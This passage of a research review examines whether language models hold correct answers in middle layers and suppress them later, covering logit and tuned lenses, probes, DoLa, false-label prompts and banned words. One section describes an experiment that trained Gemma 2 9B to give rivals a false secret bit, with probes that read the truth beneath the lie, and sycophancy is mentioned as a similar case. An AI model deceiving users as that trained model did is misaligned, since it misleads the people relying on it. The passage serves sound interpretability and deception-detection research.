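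The detour is also not necessary for getting the answer right. Deng fine-tuned a 1.5B model on correct outputs alone. It reached perfect accuracy on held-out items, but the dip, measured by moving states, nearly tripled. A second version, trained with a penalty on wrong-direction margins in the middle layers, was just as accurate and had a third of the original dip. Two models can therefore give the same correct answers with very different middle layers, and the larger dip is not a reason to call the first model less honest.

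### Answers that arrive only at the end

Some answers never become candidates before the last layer. In *MechLens*, Gao (2026) took 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and looked for the first layer at which the logit lens ranked the correct answer's first token in the top ten. In Qwen2.5-7B, 86% of the correct answers did not reach the top ten before the last layer, a pattern Gao calls "late crystallisation". Across five model families, the figure ranged from about 27% for Mistral-7B to 93% for Pythia-6.9B.

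Gao put an answer in the last-layer group whenever it had missed the top ten at every earlier layer, even if it also missed the top ten at the last layer. Despite the group's name, the figures therefore don't establish that all its answers appeared at the end. The models had no instruction tuning, and the three that Gao scored picked the single correct option on only 19 to 22% of the questions, so many answers in the group may never have reached the top ten at any layer.

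The better-supported part of the finding is that, on most of these questions, the lens showed no sign of the correct answer in the middle layers of four of the five families. Under the stricter criterion of ranking first rather than in the top ten, the correct answer's first token did not qualify at any intermediate layer of Qwen2.5-7B on any of the 817 questions. By that measure, the model had no correct candidate for later layers to discard. A tuned lens gave almost the same top-ten figure as the raw lens, but neither rules out that the middle layers carry the answer in a form that only a probe would detect.

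The delay seems to depend on the task. On sentiment labels, only 0.5% of Qwen's correct answers stayed outside the top ten until the end. In a first trial with the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the TruthfulQA figure fell from 86% to 37%, so results from untuned models may not apply to the assistants people use. Gao also reports 98% for MMLU, whereas Gupta and colleagues found that valid options reach the top places by mid-network. These results seem to conflict, probably because Gao tracked the first token of the correct answer, while Gupta and colleagues tracked the options after four solved examples had shown the model the format.

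Other work also suggests that answers appear late, though not always at the last layer. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) tracks four models as they answer short factual questions. For the first half to two thirds of the network, the model's internal state contains only a weak trace of the answer, which then appears at a single layer. Wrong answers appear in the same way. When the model narrowly misses, the right answer ranks second from the start and never ranks first.

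In arithmetic, a model's intermediate guess can be useful but unfinished. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the numbers decoded from the early and middle layers during large additions have little to do with the correct sum. The top candidates get closer to the right size around layer 28, but the correct result gains much probability only after layer 35. For smaller sums, the correct result appears as early as layer 26. If the leading number at layer 30 is off by a few hundred, it is an approximation, and replacing it with the exact sum is a revision.

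### When the wrong answer is the one that wins

Despite its title, *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) is not evidence that later layers correct early guesses. Marín wrote 300 questions on finance, medicine and transport, each with one correct and one incorrect single-token answer. He ran each question twice, once with the correct token appended and once with the incorrect one. He then used the logit lens at the appended token to measure the correct answer's share of the two answers' combined probability.

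In the second run, the correct token's share drops to 0.08 in the late layers of LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, although the title suggests that the incorrect token falls. The incorrect token is therefore about 11.5 times as probable (0.92 / 0.08). In the first run, the correct token ends with a share of 0.77 in LLaMA-2 13B and 0.76 in Mistral 7B. In both runs, the late layers give the larger share to whichever token Marín had put there.

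Marín acknowledges two possible explanations for the second run. The model may register the mismatch and reject the wrong answer, or it may conform to the appended token. The second explanation seems to fit the direction of the numbers better. A model also normally uses the state at a token to predict the next one, so a reading at the appended answer may not reflect a choice between the two answers. Marín proposes a third run with an unrelated token to help distinguish the explanations, but has not yet done it. In the two models where his patching worked properly, putting the state from the correct run into the incorrect run at a single layer did not reliably restore the correct token.

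### Two ways to decode, and what each trusts

Some methods for choosing a model's output rest on opposite assumptions about late layers. Early exit stops the computation partway and takes the answer ranked highest at that layer. DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", favors answers whose probability rose in the later layers.

The usual reason for early exit is speed. In the version that *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) describes, the model makes a prediction after every layer and stops at the first one where the top answer's probability exceeds a threshold $\lambda$:

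$$\ell_{\text{exit}} = \min\{\ell : \max_k p_{\ell}(k) > \lambda\}$$

Stopping at a middle layer and using its prediction works if the remaining layers would not have changed the answer. It would also help on the prompts with mislabelled examples that Halawi and colleagues used, where the middle layers were more accurate than the last.

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, started from the opposite observation. In LLaMA-7B, the predictions for easy words such as "was" and "the" hardly changed after the middle layers, while those for names and dates were still changing in the last few. They inferred that the late layers were adding factual knowledge. DoLa compares the final distribution $q_N$ with the distribution $q_M$ from an earlier layer, choosing the layer whose distribution differs most from the final one, and scores each token by how much it has grown:

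$$\text{score}(x) = \log \frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$

Only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the final layer's top token are eligible. Without that rule, the method would pick an absurd word whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia, although Seattle is far better known. Seattle has a high probability at every layer, and Olympia's probability rises towards the final layers. The table shows this pattern with invented numbers.

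| | Seattle | Olympia |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Final layer | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Final divided by middle | 1.1 | 6.0 |

Early exit with a threshold of 0.35 returns Seattle, and so does the full model if it picks the most probable word. DoLa returns Olympia, the correct answer, because Olympia's probability grew sixfold. If the names were swapped, so that Olympia led throughout and Seattle gained late, early exit and the full model would be right, and DoLa would replace the correct answer with Seattle.

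How well these methods work depends heavily on the model, so growth in an answer's probability in the late layers is not a reliable sign that the answer is true. DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy at picking the one correct answer on TruthfulQA from 25.6 to 32.2%. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models and found substantial gains only for the original LLaMA and, on TruthfulQA, for Pythia. For Qwen 2 72B, the same accuracy fell from 44 to 39%. They also plotted the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers layer by layer. Both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, so a comparison with earlier layers can do little to tell them apart. Gao later found a gain from 22 to 28% in Qwen2.5-7B but almost none in Llama 3.1 8B.

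Early exit also tends to save less computation in newer models. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, calculated how much computation a model could skip if the similarity between each layer's output and the final one were known in advance, with accuracy falling by at most about five percentage points. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B could skip an average of 4.7% of its layers, while Llama 3 8B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-8B could each skip less than 0.5%. OpenAI's open-weight 20B model was an exception at 7.3%. The decoding method may explain part of the problem, since Wei and colleagues in effect used the raw logit lens. Still, in most of the newer models they tested, an answer read this way from a middle layer is a poor substitute for the model's final answer.

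### How often a lost answer was a suppressed one

Because overrides are so common, anyone who sees a correct answer lead in the middle layers and then disappear has to consider how often this happens without suppression. As an invented example, suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong outputs and suppressed the right answer in 50 of them. A lens shows the right answer leading mid-network in 90% of those 50, but also in 20% of the other 950, where the model was simply mistaken.

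| | Suppressed | Mistaken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Right answer led mid-network | 45 | 190 | 235 |

A researcher who examines all 1,000 will find 235 cases in which the right answer appeared and then vanished, but only 45 of them (19%) are suppressions. The lens detects nine in ten suppressions, but most of the cases it flags are honest mistakes because honest mistakes outnumber suppressions by 19 to 1.

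A default answer alone could put the right answer in the lead by accident in twenty per cent of errors. If the middle layers favoured "A" on every four-option question, and the model's errors were spread evenly across questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D, the right answer would have led in a quarter of the errors. In other settings the rate could be much lower. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examines 73 sound clips that a model understood correctly when it heard them but got wrong when it had only its own written caption. In most cases, the wrong concept took the lead at about the depth where correct answers normally emerge and kept it, so later layers had no correct candidate to remove.

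The result is sensitive to both the number of suppressions and the accident rate, which is how often the lens shows the right answer in an ordinary mistake. If 200 of the 1,000 wrong outputs were suppressions, the lens would show the right answer in 180 of them and in 160 of the 800 mistakes, so a wrong output in which it appeared would be slightly more likely than not to be a suppression. With 50 suppressions and an accident rate of 5%, just under half of such outputs would be suppressions. Researchers can estimate the accident rate by collecting errors on questions where the model has no apparent reason to suppress the answer and counting how often the right answer ranked first at an intermediate layer.

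Researchers would have to use the same layer, or the same rule for choosing one, in both sets of questions. If a researcher checks every layer and counts a sighting wherever the right answer ranks first, each mistake has many chances to look like a suppression. If that raised the accident rate in the example from 20% to 50%, mistakes would produce 475 sightings while suppressions still produced 45, so fewer than one sighting in eleven would be a suppression.

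## Late changes that have been reported as suppression

Halawi and colleagues studied the best-known case, in which models given mislabelled examples in the prompt seem to have the right answer in their middle layers and a wrong one at the end. Later work has reported similar overrides when every example in a prompt has the same label, and when models count letters. In most of these cases, an explanation other than suppression also fits the results.

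### False labels and overthinking

Halawi and colleagues used up to 40 labelled examples per prompt and made the labels false by permuting them. For example, every business story might be labelled "science and technology" and every science story "world". They tested 11 models on 14 datasets, including sentiment, news topics and hate speech, and read each layer with the logit lens.

A layer's constant preference for one label could be mistaken for knowledge, so the researchers corrected for it. On a two-way task, they counted a layer as correct on an item if it gave the true label a higher probability than that label's median across the dataset. A layer that favoured "positive" equally for every review would score no better than chance, so the simplest kind of default guess can't explain their results.

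In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the labels in the prompt were true or false. The two accuracies diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layers, after which accuracy rose with true labels and fell with false ones. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The researchers call the fall "overthinking" because the model would have been more accurate if it had stopped at an earlier layer.

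The table gives GPT-J's average accuracy after they set the output of different components above layer 16 to zero.

| | False labels in prompt | True labels in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Late MLPs removed | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Late attention heads removed | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| All late layers removed | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Removing GPT-J's late layers raised its accuracy on the misleading prompts by ten points and lowered it only slightly on the others. Nearly all of the gain came from removing the attention heads, which, unlike MLPs, can copy from earlier examples. GPT-J is the most striking case. The same operation raised accuracy by 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, with a standard error of about 1.5 points on each accuracy. Even without its late layers, GPT-J did 16 points worse after false labels than after true ones, which means that much of the harm from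 false labels had occurred by layer 16.

Halawi and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible. A *false induction head*, as they define it, looks back at the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item and makes those labels more likely. When the new item is "beet", such a head attends to the label "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". They scored every head by how selectively it did this:

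$$\text{PM} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{same class}} a_i \; - \; \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other classes}} a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the head's attention from the new item to the label of example $i$, and $m$ is the number of labels. They took the five heads in GPT-J with the highest scores and set their output to zero. This shrank the gap in accuracy between true-label and false-label prompts by 38.9% on average, with only a small loss on true-label prompts, while removing five random heads barely helped. They chose the heads using only a toy dataset of vegetables, animals and sports, so the selection is unlikely to explain the heads' effect on the 14 other datasets. The effect was weaker when only half the labels in a prompt were false. Removing the same five heads then closed about 15% of the gap on average, and widened it on some datasets.

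On the toy dataset, these heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's. That figure is a difference, so the heads may have moved the false label ahead by copying it from the prompt, without lowering the true label's logit.

### When every example has the same label

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, used prompts that were even more one-sided. Each gave eight examples, all labelled "cat", before a description of a dog, such as "barks, fetches sticks". The test covered six models without instruction tuning, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models preferred "dog" to "cat" on at most 12% of the dog descriptions, compared with 51 to 86% when the examples were balanced between the two labels. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 86% to zero.

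To find where the labels had their effect, Liu ran Pythia-1B on the same dog description after each kind of prompt. During the run with eight "cat" labels, Liu replaced the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 at the last token with those from the balanced run. This raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the balanced run's 0.443. Both runs ended with the same description, so a difference between test items can't explain the change. Liu also tried all 560 possible sets of three layers, and the average set recovered only 18% of the gap, so the choice of layers mattered.

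The patch shows which layers carry the influence of the examples, but not that the model held "dog" and then lost it, because the replacement activations came from a prompt in which "dog" was one of the labels.

Liu bases the claim that the model first had the right answer mainly on the logit lens in Llama-3.2-1B. At layers 9 to 11, "dog" ranked above "cat" for nearly 100% of the dog descriptions, whether the prompt had eight "cat" labels or balanced labels. This figure fell to zero by layer 14 after the eight "cat" labels. But it also fell to 49% after balanced labels, so the late layers moved about half of the dog descriptions to "cat" even when the examples weren't misleading.

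The 100% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Liu scored only the descriptions of dogs. If the middle layers favoured "dog" whatever the description, they would get all of these right. Liu did confirm that eight "dog" labels make models miss cats, but checked this only in the final answers. Taking the same lens reading on descriptions of cats, or applying Halawi and colleagues' correction for standing preferences, would help to distinguish knowledge from a default preference for "dog".

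Removing heads also gave a different result in Pythia-1B than in GPT-J. When Liu zeroed the Pythia-1B heads that contributed most to "cat", the probability of "dog" stayed near zero, and accuracy after balanced labels got worse. Liu concludes that these heads promote labels in general, and that other heads can produce the same effect without them.

### Whether the examples change the question

The earlier objection was that the false label is the right answer if the task is to continue the list. Halawi and colleagues considered a version in which the model learns a new code for the classes and ignores what the labels mean. They tested it on a sentiment task by replacing "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B". The middle layers beat chance with the real words but not with the letters, though they should have performed the same in both versions if meaning played no part. In both versions,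 the last layer did worse than earlier ones.

This is good evidence that the middle layers use the ordinary meaning of "positive". It is less useful for deciding what the late layers do, because a model that judged the sentiment and then applied the prompt's code would produce the same readings. Letters have no ordinary meaning for the middle layers to use, so those layers score at chance. The last layer scores below chance because it has learned the code in the prompt, which is the reverse of the one used for scoring.

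Halawi and colleagues also tested GPT-J on prompts with random labels and prompts in which half the labels were false. It scored 15 and 12 points lower, respectively, than with true labels, compared with 28 points lower for permuted labels. These drops need not be due to suppression, even though neither kind of prompt contains a consistent rule for the model to follow. A model that faithfully continues a list of random labels will also lose accuracy, because nobody can predict the next label better than chance.

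The same objection applies to eight "cat" labels, which are strong evidence that the task is to answer "cat" every time. Liu tries to rule out this explanation with nonsense labels drawn from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". No sensible concept unites these words, so Liu argues that a model inferring the task should fall back on ordinary answers. Instead, the five words together received 42 to 67% of the probability, and "dog" received less than 0.2%. This result counts against the idea that the heads copy one particular label. But a person who saw eight descriptions labelled with these words would probably expect another of them next, rather than "dog".

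The effect of order is better evidence against the idea that the models inferred the task from all eight examples. One correctly labelled example raised accuracy from 0 to 100% when it came last, but had no effect when it came first. A model that weighed all the examples would not depend so heavily on the last one. The result fits a model that repeats the most recent label, which would score 100% on a test made up only of dogs if that label was "dog". If the models did this, the override had little to do with whether "dog" was right. That would make it more like suppression, provided the models held "dog" as their answer in the first place.

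Liu also argues that no process of inferring the task would compute the right answer in the middle layers and then discard it. Another experiment suggests that a model can do almost exactly that while correctly doing an unusual task. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models false sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=", where the answer that fits the pattern is 7. All six models picked up the pattern, and did better with more examples.

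Ye and colleagues traced the extra step in Gemma 2 9B to a group of late attention heads. On their account, the model has already computed the ordinary sum by the time it reaches each equals sign, so it predicts "2" after "1+1=", but the prompt gives "3". One set of heads records the mismatch. At the last equals sign, six other heads retrieve that record and add one to the new sum.

To test this, they replaced the six heads' outputs with their outputs on a prompt of ordinary sums. Before the change, the model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. Afterwards, it gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference.

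In the terms used here, this override is a revision. The rest of the model produces 6, the right answer to 3+3, and a few late heads use the examples in the prompt to replace it with 7, the answer those examples call for. If the description leaves out the prompt, the change looks just like suppression, because the late heads replace a right answer with a false one.

Ye and colleagues also tested what each head contributes by adding its output to a run on a trivial prompt, where the model only had to repeat a digit. One head raised the logit of the next digit up, and another raised the logits of all larger digits. A third, which had a smaller effect in the main experiment, lowered the logit of the original digit. A late head that lowers the logit of the first answer can therefore be part of doing the task properly.

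The same six heads also help Gemma with other tasks, including a simple letter-shifting cipher and addition in base 8. In base 8, 13+35 is 50, and the model seems to calculate the ordinary sum, 48, and then sometimes adjust it. When Ye and colleagues disabled the heads, the model didn't adjust any of 300 sums. They warn that removing such heads to make a model more truthful, as Halawi and colleagues' results might suggest, could make it lose useful abilities. They also speculate that sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with their users, has a similar structure, but they haven't tested this.

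Ye and colleagues describe the permuted labels as a two-step task of the same kind, in which the model first classifies the item and then swaps the label. This seems plausible, although their evidence comes from arithmetic and not from GPT-J's five heads. A harder problem is that the right answer depends on what the prompt's writer wanted. Halawi and colleagues have in mind an inexperienced programmer who keeps using the wrong method name and needs code that works. A model that copies the mistake has failed this programmer, but the same behaviour would be correct for someone who had invented a code for the labels. If the two people wrote identical prompts, the model's internal states would also be identical.

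### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, report a case without a misleading prompt. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 10,000 incomplete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. They conclude that the models often have the right count but a few late components suppress it.

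The first half of this claim rests on linear probes, one for each letter and layer, trained to predict how often the letter occurs in a word. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time at most layers on words that were not in their training data. But the model answers at the last token of the prompt, and there probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%.

The second half rests on the logit lens. Datta and colleagues took about 100 prompts that a model had answered wrongly and measured, through the layers, how far its eventual answer was ahead of the right one:

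$$\Delta_p = P(\text{model's answer}) - P(\text{right answer})$$

In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last layer's MLP widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads by 9, and the last layer's MLP by 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last layer's MLP accounted for almost the whole effect, widening the gap by about 7.5 points.

The gap can widen because the wrong answer's probability rises, even if the right answer's doesn't fall, as Datta and colleagues acknowledge. The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. When the model gets a prompt wrong, its own answer must be ahead of the right one by the last layer, so the gap has to widen somewhere unless it was already that wide at the start. Prompts that the model gets right can't serve as a comparison, because the two answers in the formula are then the same and the gap is zero at every layer.

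A comparison would be especially useful here because the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" for most words, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. Suppose that the last layers of Qwen push towards "1" on every prompt. This would make the right answer less likely for a word with two i's and more likely for a word with one. The push would then be a late default guess, unrelated to whether the model had found the right count.

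Datta and colleagues suggest that the tendency toward "1" comes from ordinary text, in which a letter most often appears only once in a word. If so, "1" is a reasonable guess without better information. Relying on it in the late layers would be a poor revision, though it would give the right count in the third of cases where the answer was 1.

The probes also leave some doubt about whether the model had a count to suppress. Researchers often check for memorisation with a control task, in which they give each word a random label and train a second probe to predict it. If the second probe succeeds, the first may also have memorised words. Datta and colleagues did not run a control task because none of the words in their training data appeared in the test data, so memorising them would not have helped. They also used the simplest kind of probe, which has little capacity to memorise.

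This answers the worry about memorisation well, but it doesn't settle whether the model had counted the letters or the probe computed the count from information about the spelling. A person can know how to spell "distribution" without having counted its i's. One could check this by using a probe to read the number of t's from the model's state when the prompt asks about i's. If that worked equally well, the state would probably contain the word's spelling rather than an answer to the question.

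The patching results support the suppression account more directly. Datta and colleagues picked prompts on which Qwen2.5-3B favoured the right count, then changed the word or the letter in each to make a second version. Patching activations from the original run into the altered one normally pushes the model back towards the original answer, but patching one attention head in the last layer shifted it away, by 10 to 15% of the difference between the two runs. At least one late component therefore seems to work against the right count on these prompts.

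Model size and instruction tuning made little difference. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had similar lens readings, and the instruction-tuned versions scored around 40%, mostly by alternating between "1" and "2". Datta and colleagues did not test a repair, so it is unknown whether any of these models would count better without interference from their late components.

### Words the model has been told not to use

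In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers, once unchanged and once with an instruction not to use the expected word. The reason for withholding an answer is therefore known. If the model says "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but avoids the word when told to, the instruction must be the cause, because nothing else in the prompt changed.

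The ban also doesn't change the correct answer. Telling a model not to say "Paris" is not evidence that France has a different capital, whereas the examples in off-by-one addition make 7 the right answer.

Rana sampled 16 answers to each question. The model used the forbidden word in 44% of answers when the word had been very likely without the ban (a probability of at least 0.8), and in 5% when it had been unlikely (under 0.2). The next table gives the average probability of the very likely words at the last layer. Rana counted a question as a success if the model avoided the word when always choosing its most probable next token.

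| | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Successes (465 questions) | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Failures (438 questions) | 0.94 | 0.86 |

These figures come from the logit lens and cover only the first token of the word, which a permitted word may also start with. The ban lowered the probability of the whole word by 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures.

The model has 28 layers, which Rana numbers from 0 to 27. Up to layer 21, the expected word had almost no probability with or without the ban. Its probability then rose quickly. In successful runs with the ban, it peaked at about layer 25 and fell again, while in failures it kept rising. Part of this contrast results from Rana sorting the questions by whether the model produced the word. But the sorting does not explain why the probability rose before it fell, or why the two groups looked almost identical without the ban.

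Rana used patching to test how late the suppression happens, taking the state at the answer position from the run without the ban and putting it into the run with the ban, one layer at a time. In 125 successes, drawn from questions at all levels of initial probability, patching after layer 25 or any earlier layer raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07. Patching after layer 26 raised it by 0.24, and patching after layer 27 raised it by 0.38. The last figure is the full effect of the ban on these questions, because replacing the final state replaces the output. Most of the suppression therefore seems to take place in the last two layers, which can still read the ban from earlier positions in the prompt.

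Even when the model succeeded in avoiding the forbidden word, the MLP in the last layer added 9.7 to the word's logit, while the attention heads subtracted only 1.2. The word's probability still fell, probably because other words gained more. In failures, the MLP added 12.4 and the attention heads subtracted 0.8. A search for suppression that looked only for components with large negative contributions could miss this case.

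Rana also checked whether possible signs of failure were more common in failures than in successes. Paying more attention to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "Do not" doesn't explain the failures, because it occurred in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. A more useful sign was that the ban itself raised the word's probability, evidently because naming a word can make a model more likely to say it. This happened in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

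These results come from a single model. They replace those in an earlier version of the paper, which had errors in the lens and the patching. Rana reran every experiment with corrected code.

In the successful runs, the curve for the right answer rises and then falls in the late layers, much like the one Halawi and colleagues found. It is fair to call the change suppression here, because the ban is not evidence about which answer is right. But the user asked for the word to be withheld and typed it into the prompt, so the model isn't hiding anything from them.

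## Testing whether the answer was present in the model

In Rana's experiment, the run without the ban shows what the model would otherwise have answered, so researchers don't have to infer the suppressed word from a middle layer. Usually the only evidence of a lost answer is the middle-layer reading, which may be wrong. Researchers can check it by testing whether the candidate still appears when they read the same model with another method, on reworded questions and on new topics. These checks apply Herrmann and Levinstein's standards of accuracy and uniformity for beliefs.

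### Probes that learn the task themselves

Researchers train a probe on correct labels, so part of its success may come from that training and not from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how large that part can be. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the internal vectors of ELMo, an older language model. They then ran the kind of control task that Datta and colleagues left out, gieach distinct word a fixed random tag from the same set of 45, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and training the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

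| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Both probes seem equally good on the real tags, but the larger one did almost as well on arbitrary tags, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo represents. When Hewitt and Liang cut the larger probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy on the real tags hardly changed.

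Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps the probe memorise. Similarly, a fall in probe accuracy from one layer to the next might mean only that memorising has become harder, which could mislead someone looking for the layer at which a model drops an answer.

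A high control score reflects more than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels measures only the probe, after a method that looked highly selective by other tests scored 74% on random tags.

The control should test for the specific confound the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the controls shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperform it. For capitals, a similar control would shuffle labels among cities of similar fame.

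### A truth reading that reverses

A probe can pass a memorisation check and still track the wrong property. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives an example that closely resembles suppression. In a simple game, the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by rewarding it for telling allies the true value and rivals the opposite value, until it gave every rival in the test a false answer.

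He then trained a probe for the true bit on conversations with allies and tested it on conversations with rivals. He scored it by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen case of 1 above a randomly chosen case of 0. A score of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the ranking is exactly reversed. The score reached 1.000 in earlier layers, began to fall around the middle of the network, and was 0.006 at the last layer. On its own, this curve suggests that the true bit was present in the model and that late layers erased it.

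But a second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 from layer 4 through the last layer, so the true bit was still present at the end. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so the first probe, trained only on allies, could have learned to track either one. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a score of 0.006 for the true bit is the same result as a score of 0.994 for the answer the game calls for.

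The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two properties may explain only part of the improvement. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may also be detecting a copy of the input that the model never used. Still, the result shows that a falling truth score does not establish that the model has stopped representing the truth. Researchers tracking a known answer through the layers should train their probe on cases where the right answer and the expected answer differ.

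### Lenses that misread a layer

The logit lens has no labels to memorise, but it assumes that a middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the last one the model had read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically gave some words more probability than the final layer did, and this bias, averaged over many texts, was 4 or 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

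Because of this bias, part of the movement from layer to layer is predictable without looking at the prompt. Belrose and colleagues conclude that a logit-lens trajectory should not be interpreted as a belief that changes with new evidence. If the lens always overestimates the probability of "Sydney" in the middle layers, "Sydney" will seem to become less likely later even if no later layer has reduced the model's support for it.

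The tuned lens largely removes the bias, but its training pulls it towards the model's final output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that, on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip that step and show the final answer. The tuned lens can therefore miss a candidate answer that is present in the model, while the raw lens can produce a spurious one. A newer method, the Jacobian lens, describes a state by how small changes to it would affect the output.

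In the wrong-dip experiments, Deng found that a tuned lens could hide a candidate answer. The dip shrank with a lens trained on the same kind of task and returned with one trained on general text. This is probably because, in the task data, a middle layer regularly favours the wrong answer before the model outputs the right one, so the lens can learn to translate the wrong answer into the right one. It is therefore better to train the lens on text unrelated to the questions under study.

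Deng also compared the raw lens with the causal measure, which calculates the dip from states moved into a neutral context. For Llama-3-8B, the raw lens gave a dip of 0.72, about thirty times the causal measure's 0.023. This error can also change which model seems to have the larger dip. In a test that removed late layers, the raw dips were larger in Llama than in Qwen2.5-7B for both failed and surviving items. On the causal measure, Qwen's dip is about 0.30 and Llama's is about 0.02.

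Deng treats the causal measure as the correct one, which seems right if the question is what a state can make the model output. But a neutral context may not bring out information the model would have used with the original prompt, so a low causal reading is weaker evidence that the information is absent than a high reading is that it is present.

Two methods can agree on average and still disagree about individual questions. In Gao's study of Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer stayed out of the top ten until the last layer on 85.9% of questions by the logit lens and 85.7% by a tuned lens. But the two lenses put the answer's first appearance at the same layer on only 74.9% of questions, so they can have agreed that it stayed out until the last layer on no more than that share. The answer therefore appeared earlier only with the tuned lens on at least 11.0% of questions, and only with the logit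 lens on at least 10.8%. On more than a fifth of the questions, whether the answer was visible before the last layer depended on the choice of lens.

The raw lens and the tuned lens can also fail in the same way. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that an attention head's output may resemble the answer only after a later MLP has processed it. Such a head scores low with either lens, so the two are not the best pair for a cross-check. A lens and a probe, or a lens and a causal measure, are less likely to fail in the same way.

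### Changing the wording and the data

If a model holds the answer to a question, rewording the question should not remove it. Yet probes often fail when questions are reworded. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a linear "honesty" direction had an almost perfect AUROC on the original wording of TruthfulQA questions. On paraphrases of held-out questions, its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five kinds of model. Replacing individual words was enough to cause the drop.

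When a probe fails on altered text, the fault could lie in the probe or in the model. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tried to separate the two by training new probes on the altered text. They added typos to true and false statements, negated them, translated them into French and Spanish, or put them in the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on a set of simple statements before the wording was changed. Across four model families, scores fell steadily as the wording became less probable under the model. They fell even for exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their usual form.

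Haller and colleagues infer that the models' representations of truth depend on familiar wording. If so, a candidate answer that disappears under an odd paraphrase may have been a real answer that the model could reach only from the original wording. A fairer test would use ordinary paraphrases that a user might type, and keep the odd ones for measuring how much the wording can change before the model loses the answer.

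Training a new probe for each wording can also mislead, by making some instructions appear to reverse the truth inside the model. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. When he trained a new probe on each version's conversations with allies, its AUROC on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on a further version and then left unchanged, scored at least 0.875 on all 14. On the version where the new probe scored 0.080, the unchanged probe scored 0.986, though both had scored perfectly on conversations with allies.

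Running a probe on new wording without retraining it tests whether the same reading carries over, and retraining it tests whether the information is still available in some form. Researchers need both results because if only one probe fails, the cause could be the probe itself.

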